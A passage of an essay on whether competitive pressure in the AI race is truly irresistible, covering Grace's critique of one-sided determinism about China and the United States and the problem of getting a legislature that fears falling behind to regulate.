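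The criticism is fairer when people treat pressure as irresistible merely because it exists. Grace suspects a habit in discussions of AI risk where "any force that isn't zero is taken to be arbitrarily intense". A company reasons this way when it says it had no choice but doesn't say how much business it would have lost by being cautious.

Some advocates of racing are determinists about only one side. They treat China as certain to race but the United States as free to decide. Grace argues that if the United States would slow down if it weren't for China, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down. These advocates are also not consistent determinists, since they support export controls, which are an attempt to change what China can do.

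Critics can still ask who would change the incentives. If Congress also acts out of fear of losing to China, as Abiri's examples suggest, anyone proposing strict American rules has to explain why Congress would pass them. Parliament could regulate the potteries because it was not competing in the pottery trade. But if a legislature sees itself as a competitor in the AI race, reformers would need voters, courts or a frightening accident to outweigh its fear of falling behind.
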